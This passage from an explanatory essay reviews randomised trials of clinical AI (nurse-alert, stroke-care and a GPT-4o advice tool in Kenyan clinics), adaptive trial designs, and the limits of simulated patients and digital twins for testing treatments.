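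CONCERN's results are impressive, with about one fewer death per 250 patients. The model detects when nurses check on a patient more often than usual or at unusual times. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* quotes one of its developers, Sarah Rossetti, as saying that it wouldn't work without the nurses' expert opinions. The trial is therefore good evidence that hospitals can save lives by passing on nurses' suspicions sooner, but it doesn't test an AI that disagrees with the nurses.

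#### Stroke care in China

The stroke system's advantage was still present after a year, when 4.0% of its patients had suffered a new stroke, heart attack or vascular death, compared with 5.5% of the other patients. Rates of disability and of death from any cause did not differ significantly, which one physician who rated the study found slightly anomalous.

The researchers randomised whole hospitals. Patients in the same hospital share its staff and habits, so the 21,603 patients gave less information than the same number randomised individually would have. The estimated reduction was 26%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 42%, about as wide as one would expect from 8,000 individually randomised patients.

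It is also unclear how the system helped. Patients received 91.4% of the recommended elements of care with it and 89.8% without it, which seems a small difference to have prevented a quarter of these events. BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care* notes the researchers' caution that differences in care patterns and in later outpatient care might have affected the results. Specialists also already accepted the system's evidence-based recommendations, which made the trial easy to justify but left the system little chance to show better judgement than theirs.

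#### A language model in Kenyan clinics

The Kenyan trial comes closest to testing general medical advice. Its clinicians were clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and handle much of the country's primary care. Agweyu and colleagues randomised the officers instead of the patients, because an officer who had learned something from the AI would still know it when treating the next patient. GPT-4o showed a green, yellow or red signal according to how serious a problem it had found, and the officer could ignore the signal.

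Treatment failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering from a missed diagnosis. It was slightly more common with the AI, but the clinics' patients were split very unevenly between the two groups. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the group without it, while another had 90 and 585. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the AI prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients. The interval ran from 13 fewer failures to one more, so the AI may have helped a little or not at all.

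The trial was planned to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic. Seventeen patients without the AI and 14 with it died or went into hospital. A trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in events that rare.

Expert opinion was more favourable. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the AI. Perhaps better decisions led to benefits too small or too late for the trial to detect, or perhaps the AI mainly improved what officers wrote down. The main outcome also partly depended on expert opinion, because physicians decided which events counted as treatment failures, though they didn't know which group a patient was in.

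The trial provides even less evidence about what the AI could have achieved alone. The physicians examined 1,000 of its red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Following the AI more closely might have produced better results, but no group of patients was treated that way.

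#### Doctor plus AI

All four trials tested clinicians who received an AI's output and remained free to overrule it. This design is reasonable if hospitals intend to use AI this way, and *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* finds that results have varied with how closely systems fit into clinical work. But the four trials' results don't separate the AI's judgement from the clinicians'.

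Trials of AI acting alone are rarer and mostly concern diagnosis. Genin and Grote describe one in which an AI diagnosed childhood cataracts less accurately than senior consultants, although an earlier study on past cases had found it better. The US National Institutes of Health has since funded a randomised trial of autonomous AI that screens for eye damage from diabetes. In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, a panel of experts agreed that many ethical concerns about such trials were longstanding in clinical research.

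Researchers are also trying to find out which actions produce the benefit. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a planned stepped-wedge trial, in which groups of patients switch from usual care to the AI at different, randomly chosen times until all have it. The trial will count cardiac arrests and record what doctors do after each alert, such as moving the patient to intensive care. This is the credit assignment problem again, but researchers cannot replay a patient's case to test a different action.

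### Adaptive trials

An ordinary trial assigns patients to treatments in the same proportions throughout, whatever the results so far. In an adaptive trial of the kind London defends, researchers change the proportions as results arrive. Suppose 20 patients have received each of two treatments, and five have died on A and three on B. If the researchers started with no opinion about either death rate, they would now calculate about a 77% probability that B is better. They might give the next patient a 77% chance of receiving B, then update the figure after seeing the result.

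This resembles AlphaGo's search, which tried promising moves more often but kept exploring others. Results from later patients on A will show whether B's early lead was luck, and if B really is better, fewer people get the worse treatment.

Critics object that the trial leaves equipoise as soon as the proportions change, and ask why anyone should receive A if the researchers think B is probably better. They also say that patients who join early bear more of the risk. London replies that the proportions should represent groups of experts rather than the beliefs of one decision-maker. Some experts change their minds after a few results, while others wait for more. As long as some competent doctors would still choose A for a patient, the patient may receive it.

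That answers the objection well, but somebody still has to decide when the remaining supporters of A no longer count as reasonable. The earlier limit applies again, because an adaptive trial can include only treatments that some experts already support.

Uneven groups also make a trial less precise for its size. Splitting 1,000 patients evenly puts 500 on the worse treatment. A trial that gave 80% of patients the better treatment would need about 1,560 patients for the same precision, and about 310 of them would get the worse one. Patients outside the trial would wait longer for the answer. London reports an apparent consensus that adapting the split as results come in is less efficient than an even split when there are only two treatments. Adapting does better with several treatments, a shared comparison group and quick results. Slow results limit how much a trial can adapt. If 500 patients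 join each month and the outcome is survival after a year, 6,000 will have joined before the first of them completes the year.

### Simulated patients

A simulator would remove the ethical problem, because a program could lose millions of simulated patients without hurting anyone. *Medical World Model* (2026), a review of such simulators, ranks them by what they can do. The simplest only summarise a patient's condition or forecast its course. More advanced ones predict the outcome of one treatment, then compare several treatments, and the most advanced plan a whole course of treatment. The review found many simulators that forecast but few that credibly compare treatments. It found no simulator for planning treatment that researchers had validated prospectively in patient care.

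The best evidence comes from diabetes, where researchers have tested digital twins, computer models fitted to individual patients. In a four-week trial with 28 patients, those whose care used a twin kept their blood sugar in the target range more of the time, by seven percentage points. A six-month trial with 72 patients found an improvement of five points. Both were small. Diabetes is unusually well suited to digital twins because scientists know the equations that link insulin and blood sugar fairly well, the main decisions are how much insulin to give and when, and a sensor can check the predictions continuously.

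Elsewhere, simulators have to learn from hospital records, which are confounded by how doctors choose treatments. Suppose 85% of patients would survive on the usual drug and 80% on a newer one, but doctors have given the newer drug mainly to people who were already recovering. A simulator trained on those records might predict that 95% survive on the newer drug. A program that practised on a million simulated patients would then choose that drug and score 95%. More practice would reinforce the mistake, because the same simulator is used to train the program and to score it. In Go, a program that overrates a move will lose games under the real rules.

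The program will also select for such errors, even if no one intends it to. Suppose it can choose among 25 treatments that all have a true survival rate of 80%, and the simulator's estimates are typically wrong by three percentage points in either direction. The highest of the 25 estimates will be about 86% on average. The program will pick that treatment and appear to have found a six-point improvement that doesn't exist.

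Researchers can check a simulator against completed trials. The review describes TRIALSCOPE, which simulated 11 lung cancer trials and matched the published result in all nine that had one. This is encouraging, but TRIALSCOPE predicts average effects in large groups, not what would happen to one patient under each treatment. Researchers also can't use past trials to check its predictions for a treatment considered too risky to test.

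The review recommends that physicians judge whether simulated patients look plausible before a hospital runs the system silently and then tries it in patient care. Physicians could catch a simulated tumour that shrinks in an anatomically impossible way, but they might also reject a correct prediction because it surprised them.
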